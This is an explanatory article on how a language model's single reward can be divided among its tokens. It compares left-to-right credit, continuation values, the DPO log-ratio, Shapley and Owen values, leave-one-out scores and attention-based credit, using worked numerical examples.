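# Order dependence when a language model's reward is divided among its tokens

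## What does it mean to divide one reward among the tokens of a response?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a process caused its result. For a language model, the process is writing a response, and the result is a score called the reward. Most training setups produce one reward for the whole response. Several methods then divide that reward among the response's tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The share given to a token, or to a longer span, is its token credit.

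People can use token credits to train a model, by making tokens with high credit more likely, and to diagnose which words a good or bad score depends on. But the reward of a text is rarely the sum of separate rewards for its words, so a word's credit can depend on the order in which we count the words. The same word can get positive credit under one reasonable order and negative credit under another.

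### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the token joins the end of the text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The prompt plus the tokens written so far is the prefix. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the prefix is the "state" and the next token is the "action". Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that the step from one state to the next is plain string concatenation, so all the chance in the process comes from the model's own draws. (Diffusion language models, the subject of *DTCA* (2026), do not write in sequence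 and fall outside this description.)

When the response is complete, a scorer rates it. One common scorer is a reward model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a language model with a new output layer that yields a single number. The layer computes this number from the model's internal state at the last token, after the model has processed the whole text. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response a human annotator preferred. The usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the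 scale is arbitrary.

For mathematics and programming, an answer checker can compute the reward without a learned model. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and returns a reward of 1 if it equals 77. If the prompt asks for a Fibonacci function, the checker runs the code on inputs with known outputs. Some setups give partial reward when only some of these tests pass.

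Either way the result is one number, and the response can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. A response that long can get a reward of 0 because of one algebra mistake among hundreds of correct lines, or a reward of 1 despite a false start that the model later corrected. The reward is the same wherever the mistake or false start occurs.

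### What training does with the score

The standard training methods, called policy gradients, all share one update rule. In Lambert's account, the token at position t moves the model's parameters like this:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; w_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_t.$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t after its prefix. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The sign of the weight w_t determines whether training makes the token more or less likely after that prefix, and its size determines how far the parameters move. In training, dividing the reward therefore means choosing a weight for each token.

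The oldest approach, the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE, gives every token the response's full reward as its weight instead of dividing it. Shen and colleagues rederive why this works. Averaged over all the responses the model might write, the update points in exactly the direction that raises the expected reward. A token that doesn't affect the score gets a positive weight in good responses and a smaller or negative one in bad responses, but these undeserved updates cancel out over enough samples. With fewer samples, the updates are noisy. Dividing the reward is mainly a way to get the same average update from fewer samples, but a badly chosen division can change that average.

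Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the workhorse of early chatbot training, does work with a separate reward for each token. In the recipe that Shen and colleagues give, the last token receives the scorer's full number. Every token, the last one included, also receives the term

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where x is the prompt, y_t the token, y_{<t} the tokens before it, π_θ the probability under the model in training, and π_ref the probability under a frozen earlier copy of the model. The term is a penalty on tokens that the current model favours more than the old copy did, and β sets its strength. So far nearly all the reward still sits at the end. A second network, the critic, spreads it backwards. For each prefix the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Lambert sums up the reward model's task as "How good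 is this whole answer?" and the critic's as "How much reward remains from here?" If the critic's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when a token arrives, that token gets a weight of about +0.4 in the simplest variant, leaving the penalty aside.

The critic is often about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train when only the last token carries a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops it. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets the weight

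$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s},$$

where R_i is its reward, μ the group's mean reward and s the group's standard deviation. Take four attempts at a problem, two right and two wrong. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every token of a right answer gets +1 and every token of a wrong answer gets −1, sound steps included. Strictly speaking this is no division, since the tokens do not share the number; each of them gets all of it. Lambert connects the practice to a different way of framing the task, in which the whole response counts as a single action with a single reward and the question of shares never comes up. Zhang judges the shared weight crude but workable for single responses, and much weaker for software agents that take dozens of turns before any reward arrives.

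### Tokens as players in a game

If one number is too little information, we can collect more by scoring parts of the response. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in language-model training, using terms from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something jointly might share the proceeds. The players are the units of the text, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. A coalition S is any subset of them. Its value v(S) is the score of the response when only the units in S are kept, in their original order. *SCAR* sets the value of the empty coalition to 0 and replaces missing units with blank spaces when it runs the reward model.

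The marginal contribution of token i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

Most proposals for dividing a reward also require the credits to sum to the total reward, which is v of the full response. This requirement is full allocation, known in the literature as efficiency.

A small example will serve from here on. Suppose someone asks a model how a film was, and the scorer rates how favourable the reply is. Each word counts as one token, and the scores are invented:

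| Text | Score v |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |
| "good" | +3 |
| "not good" | −2 |

A model replies "not bad" and earns a reward of +2. How much of that reward is due to "bad" depends on whether the word is added before or after "not", even though the finished response and the scorer stay the same. Added first, to the empty text, "bad" lowers the score from 0 to −3, a contribution of −3. Added after "not", it raises the score from −1 to +2, a contribution of +3.

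The other word's credit changes to compensate. If "not" comes first, it gets −1 and "bad" gets +3. If "bad" comes first, it gets −3 and "not" gets +5, because adding "not" raises the score from −3 to +2. Both pairs sum to +2, so full allocation gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The order matters because the words score −1 and −3 separately, for a total of −4, but the phrase scores +2. The 6-point difference comes from combining the words, and all of it goes to whichever word is added second. If the phrase had scored −4, each word would have received the same credit in either order.

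A rule for dividing the reward must therefore specify how to handle the order in which tokens are added. Left-to-right methods such as *RED* (2024) credit each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is appended. The Shapley value, which Cao and colleagues use, averages a token's marginal contributions over all possible orders.

### Two different questions

Before choosing between such rules, it helps to ask what the credits are for, because a token's contribution can mean two things. It can mean how much choosing that token during writing changed the expected reward, or how much the token affects the scorer's rating of the finished text.

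The answer to the first question depends on the model as well as the text. The natural quantity to use is the continuation value of a prefix, which is the expected final reward if the current model finishes the response from there. Suppose that "not bad" earns a reward of 2 and "not good" earns −2, and that after "not" the model writes "bad" nine times in ten and "good" once in ten, then stops. The continuation value of the prefix ending in "not" is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. Writing "bad" raises it to 2, a gain of 0.4, which is small because a favourable ending was already likely. If the odds are reversed, the continuation value before the choice is −1.6, and the same word raises it by 3.6. Reinforcement learning calls this gain the advantage, which Shen and colleagues define as the expected reward with this token fixed minus the average expected reward from the same prefix. The critic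 in PPO is an attempt to estimate it.

The answer to the second question doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write each continuation. The scores of "not", "bad" and "not bad" are the same under either set of odds, and so is every division computed from them alone. This makes the question useful for checking whether a reward model overreacts to a single word. The two questions can also give different values for the same fragment. For example, "not" scores −1 as a piece of text, but its continuation value under the first set of odds is +1.6.

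The gap between them becomes very wide with an answer checker. In the primes problem, the final 77 earns a reward of 1 even with all the working blanked out, while the working without the final answer earns 0. Coalition values therefore give all the credit to the answer and none to the reasoning, which correctly describes what the checker reads but doesn't help explain how the model reached the answer. Cao and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which assumes that the scorer can meaningfully rate partial text. The first question still has a good answer. A model that had started its list of primes with 1 would probably have answered 78, so leaving 1 out raised the expected reward, even though the checker never reads the list.

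Even the first question is underspecified. Zhang defines credit in general as a contrast between the unit that occurred and some reference unit, under some rule for how the text continues. Changing the reference or the rule changes the credit. For example, the advantage compares "bad" with the model's average choice at that point, whereas comparing "bad" with "good" would give 2 − (−2) = 4, whatever probabilities the model gives the two words.

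Coalition values can also mix the two questions. Cao and colleagues remark that v(S) would ideally be the expected reward when the units in S stay fixed and the current model fills in the rest, but they use blank spaces as a practical substitute. When S is the first few tokens of the response, the ideal value is exactly the continuation value. For a coalition such as "bad" alone, the model would have to choose an opening word to suit a second word already in place, which a model that writes from left to right does not do, so the ideal value is not a continuation value.

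## How is credit computed from left to right?

Left-to-right credit follows the order in which the model wrote the text. It needs a function F that assigns a number to every prefix, from the bare prompt to the finished response. The credit of the token at position t is the change in F when that token joins the end:

$$c_t = F(x, y_{\le t}) - F(x, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the prompt, y_{<t} the tokens before position t, and y_{≤t} the same tokens with y_t added. If F is the score in the film example, these are the credits with "not" added first: −1 for "not" and +3 for "bad".

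When we add up the credits of a response of T tokens, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = F(x, y) - F(x).$$

This is a telescoping sum. In the film example, the empty text scores 0, so the credits sum to the full reward of +2. A real reward model can give the prompt alone any score. If the prompt scores 0.5 and the finished response scores 2, the credits sum to 1.5. Full allocation then holds only if we subtract the prompt's score from the reward. Every response to the same prompt loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

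The credits add up to the correct total even if F's values at the intermediate prefixes are random, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual credits mean anything. Telescoping also makes it easy to change the size of the unit that receives credit. A phrase's credit is F at its end minus F at its start, which equals the sum of its tokens' credits.

Zhang traces the idea to RUDDER, a 2019 method for reinforcement learning in general. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial history and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Later methods for language models differ mainly in where they get F.

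### Scoring the unfinished text

Using an existing reward model to score prefixes takes the least extra work. The model's output layer normally reads the internal state at the last token, but the network also computes a state at every earlier token. In a network that processes text from left to right, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. *RED* applies the output layer at every position and subtracts each score from the next to get each token's credit. This takes one pass over the response and no retraining of the reward model.

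The paper illustrates this with the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The reply begins with "Yes", restates the claim and scores 0.8. The standard recipe puts the whole 0.8 on the end marker, while *RED* gives the largest credit to "Yes" and smaller positive or negative credits to the other tokens. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the reward *RED* spreads out, and the rest stays on the final token. Spreading all of it worked well in most of the paper's experiments.

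The method relies on the reward model giving sensible scores to unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual training does not guarantee this. Training compares only finished responses, so a reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still give any score to unfinished text. In the paper's extreme case, the model scores every unfinished text 0 and gives the correct score at the last token. Computing credit from left to right with that model would put the entire reward back on the last token.

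The theorem describes what the training formula permits, but measurements of how real reward models behave are mixed. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of chatbot responses with a known preference, cut both responses to the same length, and checked whether reward models scored the start of the preferred one higher. The models did so in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

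Part of that poor result comes from the text itself, since the first few words of two answers often don't reveal which answer will end up better. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human judges, decide which fragment was better as it stood. The reward models agreed with those judgments more than 65% of the time at every length, but at 5 tokens the judgments matched the final preference in fewer than 45% of pairs. This suggests that a reward model rates the text written so far with some skill, but that this rating poorly predicts the quality of the finished response.

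*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable results. On 50 prompts, the correlation between a reward model's partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Some of that rise is inevitable, because a longer prefix shares more of its text with the finished response. A high correlation is also weaker evidence that credits are accurate than that scores are. A token's credit is the difference between the scores of two neighbouring prefixes, which is usually small, so errors that hardly affect the correlation can still be larger than the credit.

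One fix is to train the reward model on partial responses. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each pair at every length and label the prefix of the preferred response as the winner. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response. The score F assigns to a prefix is now a forecast that depends on how the people or models that wrote the training responses tended to continue such openings.

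*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a prefix the score of its best possible completion. A token therefore loses credit if it rules out the best remaining completion, and no token can gain credit.

### Forecasting the final reward

When F is the continuation value, V, it forecasts the reward for the model that is writing, and a token's credit is its advantage. The credits sum to R − V₀, where R is the reward and V₀ is the continuation value of the prompt alone. *OPPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, calls this total the "credit budget". A response whose reward equals the model's average on that prompt has a budget of zero, however high the reward is.

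Credits of this kind also average to zero at every position. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the probability p of each possible token a:

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{prefix}) \, V(\text{prefix} + a).$$

If we subtract V(prefix) from both sides, the left side becomes 0 and the right side becomes the average credit, so the average credit is 0. After "not" in the film example, the next token's credit is 0.4 nine times in ten and −3.6 once in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.

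Suppose also that this model always opens with "not". The bare prompt and the prefix ending in "not" then have the same continuation value, 1.6, so "not" gets a credit of 0. The credit for "bad" is +0.4. When F is the score of the fragment, "not" gets −1 and "bad" gets +3. Both calculations go from left to right, but they use different values of F.

The true continuation value is an average over all possible endings, so in practice we have to estimate it. PPO does this with a trained network called a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested such critics on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat random choice at ranking alternative next steps. Its own method instead has the current model finish the solution K times from a given prefix and takes the average reward as the value. This estimate is unbiased even when K = 1. To save computation, *VinePPO* estimates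 values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and gives every token in a step the same credit. The extra completions are used only to estimate values, and the model isn't trained on them.

Sampling is expensive and noisy. A solution with 10 steps and 8 completions per step needs 80 extra completions, a count given by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a true value near 0.5, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of

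$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{K} + \frac{0.25}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}},$$

which is 0.25 when K is 8. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take 5,000 completions per prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so for many steps the noise in a single credit is larger than the credit.

Rounding errors also add some noise. They depend on how the software groups its calculations, so feeding a prefix back into a model doesn't exactly restore the state in which it first wrote the next token. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured this effect on grade-school mathematics problems, at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. Credit in that paper compares the chosen token with the runner-up rather than with the average choice.

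Running the same batch of requests twice, with the same random seeds and the saved internal state, changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of the cases where at least one measurement was not zero. Re-feeding the prefix raised this disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero credit, and sign reversals stayed at or below 6.2%. The errors showed no detectable bias, so training that averages over many tokens is largely safe, but a list of "critical tokens" chosen by a cutoff is much less stable. In Matteson's test, software routines that fix the order of the arithmetic eliminated the disagreement.

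Later methods mostly use units larger than a token to reduce computation and noise. Zhang describes SPO, which estimates values only at cut points between segments of the reasoning, and TEMPO, which branches a response into a tree and passes rewards from the ends of the branches back up the tree. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model mark off its own "thoughts" as it writes, then returns to the start of a thought and samples a replacement. According to the paper, single tokens are too fine a unit when the only reward comes at the end.

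*Trust the Critic More* (2026) assigns credit to chunks of up to 10,000 tokens. The model writes several alternative chunks from the same prefix, and a critic estimates the value at the end of each. A chunk's credit is its value minus the group's average. That average serves as an estimate of the shared prefix's value, so the credit still estimates V after the chunk minus V before it. To make the critic more reliable, the method shows it earlier successful solutions to the same problem when available. Most language-model training still gives every token the same signal, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as an open question whether methods that depend more on estimated values can do better.

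### Comparing two models' probabilities

A further source of F is a pair of language models. One is a reference model, and the other is a copy that someone has tuned towards better responses. The credit of a token is

$$c_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where π is the probability under the tuned model, π_ref the probability under the reference, and β a positive constant. A token gets positive credit if tuning made it more likely. The same ratio appears with a minus sign in PPO's penalty, where π is the model in training. Here the tuned model acts as a scorer.

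This is also left-to-right credit, where F is β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole prefix. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and adding a token changes F by β times that token's log-ratio. F is 0 for the prompt alone.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, connect these credits to the reward. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Suppose that tuning has reached the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference. Then

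$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t}).$$

Here r_t is any reward given at that token, and V* is the expected future reward minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model, under the best trade-off between the two. When the reward comes only at the end, each token before the last gets the change in V* as its credit, and the last token gets the reward minus the previous V*.

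Rafailov and colleagues tuned a small model to summarize Reddit posts, then scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. One described an entry-level position with a salary of $38,000, and in the other they changed these details to a management position and $250,000. The credits differed at the tokens for the wrong salary and position, while the other tokens kept similar values. The example is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative observation that needs larger tests.

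Yuan and colleagues give a formula for the F behind these credits:

$$F(\text{prefix}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, \text{prefix} \right],$$

where r(y) is the log-ratio credit of the whole response and the average runs over the reference model's completions. This exponential average lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. It approaches the average when β is very large and the maximum when β is close to 0. They argue that the middle position should make it more accurate than either end, since a weak model may rarely find a correct completion and the maximum is too optimistic. That argument assumes we want to know how promising a prefix is in general. If we want the current model's expected reward, the ordinary average over its own completions is already the right quantity.

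The formula also holds for any two language models, tuned or not, because it follows from how probabilities multiply. It doesn't show that the credits track quality, which depends on whether tuning has made r(y) match the reward.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps this match up to date during training. In its method, PRIME, the model in training writes four responses to each prompt, and an answer checker marks each one right or wrong. PRIME then adjusts a separate scoring model so that its summed log-ratio, put through the logistic function, predicts those marks, and computes the token credits after this update. The scorer needs no labels for individual steps, and regular updates make its errors harder for the model in training to exploit than those of a fixed scorer. To get a token's training weight, PRIME subtracts a baseline from the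 credits, adds them up from that token to the end of the response, and combines the sum with the checker's reward for the whole response.

### Two tokens under each rule

A small example shows how far these choices can differ. A response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The model gets the first token right with probability 0.5. It then gets the second right with probability 0.9 in case A and 0.1 in case B. Suppose that in both cases it has just written the correct response.

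In case A, the continuation value of the prompt is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It rises to 0.9 after the first token and to 1 after the second, so the credits are +0.45 and +0.10. In case B, the values are 0.05, 0.1 and 1, so the credits are +0.05 and +0.90. If the answer checker is applied to the bare prefix instead, the values are 0 for the prompt, 0 after the first token and 1 after the second, so the credits are 0 and 1 in both cases.

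In the table's log-ratio rows, the reference is the model that wrote the response, and the tuned model has reached the best trade-off described above.

| Source of F | Case A: first token | Case A: second token | Case B: first token | Case B: second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's score of the bare prefix | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continuation value | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Log-ratio, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
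| Log-ratio, β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Best possible completion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The continuation value puts most of the credit on the first token in case A, because a model that gets that token right will usually succeed. In case B, the second token is harder to get right and receives nearly all the credit. With β = 1, the log-ratio credits are close to these. With β = 0.1, the tuned model picks the right token almost every time, so a token's credit is roughly 0.1 × log(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference model. The first token has p = 0.5 in both cases, so its credit is about 0.07 in both, even though it raises the chance of success by 0.45 in case A and only 0.05 in case B.

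The rules also differ in how they credit a wrong first token, after which no ending can earn the reward. In case A, the continuation value falls from 0.45 to 0, so the token gets −0.45. The best-completion rule gives it −1. The checker's score of the bare prefix stays at 0, so a wrong first token gets zero credit, the same as a right one.

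## How do symmetric rules divide the same reward, and why do they disagree?

When credit is assigned from left to right, "bad" gets +3 in the reply "not bad", and the −3 that it scores without "not" is ignored. A symmetric rule also counts what "bad" adds when it comes first. The best-known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. According to Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Shapley began by asking what a player can reasonably expect from taking part in a game, but the conditions he imposed made the answer more of a standard for how players ought to share the proceeds.

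### Averaging over every order

Relying on a single order also causes problems outside language models. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) considers questions such as why a retailer's average inventory fell. Its method replaces the old parts of a causal model of the business, such as the demand forecast, with the new versions one at a time. How much each replacement changes the average depends on which parts have already been replaced, so an attribution based on one order risks being arbitrary. Shapley's solution averages each part's contribution over all orders.

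For a response of n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi) \right],$$

where π runs over the n! possible orders and B_i^π is the set of units that come before i in order π. These are orders of adding words, and the words themselves never change places in the text. If "bad" joins first and "not" second, the scorer rates "bad" and then "not bad". It never rates "bad not".

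In the film example, "not" contributes −1 in one order and +5 in the other, so its Shapley value is +2. "Bad" contributes +3 and −3 in those same orders, so its Shapley value is 0. The two values add up to the reward of +2. "Bad" gets 0 despite having a large effect in both orders, because the two effects cancel.

Many orders lead to the same calculation, because a unit's contribution depends only on which units are already present. If a coalition S has s members, they can arrive before unit i in s! orders, and the remaining units can arrive after it in (n − s − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders this way gives the formula by subsets:

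$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

With three units, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two other units alone, and 1/3 for joining both. With n units, every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every possible v:

- Full allocation: the credits sum to the total reward.
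- Symmetry: two units that add the same value to every coalition of the other units get the same credit.
- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, each credit is the same weighted sum of the credits under the two scores.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the score gets zero credit.

Shapley's own list had three axioms. In his version of full allocation, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, any group of players that determines the whole value must also receive all of it. The players outside the group then receive nothing in total, so a separate null-player axiom is unnecessary.

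Left-to-right credit satisfies every axiom on the list except symmetry. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) note in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* that any weighted average over orders satisfies the other three, including one that puts all the weight on a single order. For a given v, the choice between the Shapley value and left-to-right credit therefore depends on whether to require symmetry. Sometimes symmetry is an obvious requirement. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), for example, uses the Shapley value to divide a reward among several candidate answers to one prompt, and the order of the answers doesn't affect that reward. The case for symmetry is less obvious for the tokens of a single response, because they have a natural order.

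### How *SCAR* applies the Shapley value to text

Cao and colleagues first cut the response into units. The units are tokens in very short responses, phrases from a parser's grammatical tree in medium ones, and sentences in long ones. The reward model then rates coalitions of these units, with blanks in place of the missing ones.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added unit, so a response with 20 units requires 2²⁰ ratings, or about a million. *SCAR* reduces this number with the Owen value, a 1977 variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. Here the groups are branches of the parse tree. To compute a unit's credit, the method tries different subsets of the unit's own group but adds or omits every other group as a block.

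Suppose a response has four words grouped into two pairs. Under the Shapley value, the first word's credit depends on what it adds to each of the eight coalitions of the other three words. Under the Owen value, only four of these coalitions count, because the word's partner can be present or absent, but the words in the other pair must be present or absent together. With nested groups, the number of ratings grows with the square of the number of units, so 20 units require hundreds of ratings.

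The Owen value is a separate rule from the Shapley value, although Cao and colleagues call it an approximation, and more computation doesn't make the two agree. For example, suppose three words score 1 together and 0 if any is missing. The Shapley value gives each word 1/3. If the parser pairs the first two words, the Owen value uses only the four orders in which those two are added consecutively. The third word completes the text in two of these orders and each paired word completes it in one, so the credits are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, even though the three words contribute equally to every coalition. The Owen value treats units within a group alike, and groups alike, but a unit's credit also depends on where the parser puts it.

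The method places the credit for a phrase or sentence on its last token as a reward. In a five-token phrase with a credit of +2, the first four tokens therefore receive 0 and the last receives +2, apart from the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the reward the method divides, and the rest stays at the end of the response. Cao and colleagues used 0.8 for film reviews and instruction following and 1 for summaries, and they argue that the choice of α doesn't change which model is optimal.

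In one of their examples, the model continues a prompt about a film's scenes by calling them disturbing to sit through, but part of a powerful and moving story. The reward is +10, of which "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2. Several words in the opening clause get negative credits, as low as −1.8.

Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, *SCAR*'s choice of 0 for the empty coalition affects the signs of the credits. Suppose we add 2 to every score in the film example except the empty text's, which stays at 0. The first word to join now gets 2 extra points. Each word is first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values rise by 1, and the credit for "bad" changes from 0 to +1. Left-to-right credit gives both extra points to "not", which changes from −1 to +1. In a longer response, the Shapley value divides such a shift equally among all units, while left-to-right credit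 gives it all to the first.

The reward model must also score very unusual text. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of the creators of *SCAR*, criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial responses, which lie outside the reward model's training data. The same objection applies to *SCAR*, probably with more force, because a prefix reads like the beginning of a normal response and few coalitions are prefixes. A 20-unit response has about a million coalitions, of which only 21 are prefixes, counting the empty text and the full response. Nearly all the others have gaps in the middle. Many are also short. Each coalition size has equal weight, so in a 100-token response, half of the weight falls on coalitions with fewer than 50 tokens.

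### Leave-one-out scores and attention weights

A cheaper way to treat all units alike is to remove one unit at a time from the finished response. The leave-one-out score of unit i is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

where N is the set of all units. This takes one extra rating per unit. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, place it in the same broad family as the Shapley value, since both compare scores with and without some of the input. For the last token of a response, the leave-one-out score equals the left-to-right credit, because all the other tokens come before it.

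In the film example, removing "not" lowers the score from +2 to −3, so "not" gets +5. Removing "bad" lowers it from +2 to −1, so "bad" gets +3. Each credit correctly measures how much the score would fall without that word, but the credits sum to 8, four times the reward, so they don't divide it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the extreme case to motivate Shapley's rule. If a project is worth 1 with all its members and 0 if any one is missing, this method credits every member with 1, although the total to be divided is only 1.

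Attention weights give a division that sums to the reward. Most reward models use attention, a mechanism that combines information from different tokens according to a set of weights. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward using these weights, in a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC). The method takes the weights that the reward model's last layer applies when it computes the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response's tokens. Each token's credit is its weight times the reward. The reward model has already computed the weights while scoring the response, so the division takes almost no extra computation.

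Attention weights cannot be negative, so every credit has the same sign as the total reward. If the reward were 2 and "not" had a weight of 0.3 and "bad" 0.7, the credits would be +0.6 and +1.4, and no other weights could make either negative. If a response's reward is 0, every token gets 0, even if one sentence greatly helped and another did equal damage.

Cao and colleagues add that attention was not designed to measure contributions, that researchers dispute whether it can, and that the last layer leaves out much of the processing in earlier layers. In their film-review example, ABC gives a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost nothing to important earlier words.

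*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate how the reward would change if the model in training made each of its chosen tokens slightly more likely. This also takes little compute, because one backward pass through the reward model gives the gradients at every position. As with leave-one-out, the estimate for each token assumes that all the other tokens are in place.

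The method then converts the estimates into positive factors that average 1 and multiplies the response's shared GRPO weight by them. If the response did better than its group, a token with a poor estimate gets a smaller positive weight. By contrast, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and left-to-right credit can all give a token credit with the opposite sign to the reward.

### Interaction terms

To find out why the Shapley value and left-to-right credit differ, we can split v into parts. The interaction term d(S) is the part of the value that appears only when all members of the set S are present. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these terms in 1959 and called them dividends. When the empty text has value 0, Dehez gives the first few as

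$$
\begin{aligned}
d(i) &= v(i), \\
d(i,j) &= v(i,j) - v(i) - v(j), \\
d(i,j,k) &= v(i,j,k) - v(i,j) - v(i,k) - v(j,k) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k).
\end{aligned}
$$

In general, d(S) is v(S) minus the terms of all smaller sets inside S. The value of any coalition is then the sum of the terms of all the sets it contains. For "not bad", the single-word terms are −1 and −3, and the term for the pair is

$$d(\text{not}, \text{bad}) = 2 - (-1) - (-3) = 6.$$

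Adding the three terms gives the reward, −1 − 3 + 6 = 2.

When a unit joins a coalition, the only new terms are those of sets that contain this unit and whose other members are already present. Its marginal contribution is the sum of these terms, an identity that both Kroupa and colleagues and Gevaert and Saeys use. If units join from left to right, the term d(S) appears when the last member of S arrives, and that member gets all of it:

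$$c_i = \sum_{S \,:\, i \text{ is last in } S} d(S).$$

The Shapley value averages over all orders. Each member of S comes last among the members of S equally often, so each gets an equal share of the term:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}.$$

Left-to-right credit for "bad" is therefore −3 + 6 = 3, and its Shapley value is −3 + 3 = 0. Left-to-right credit for "not" is −1, and its Shapley value is −1 + 3 = 2. These values match the results from the two orders.

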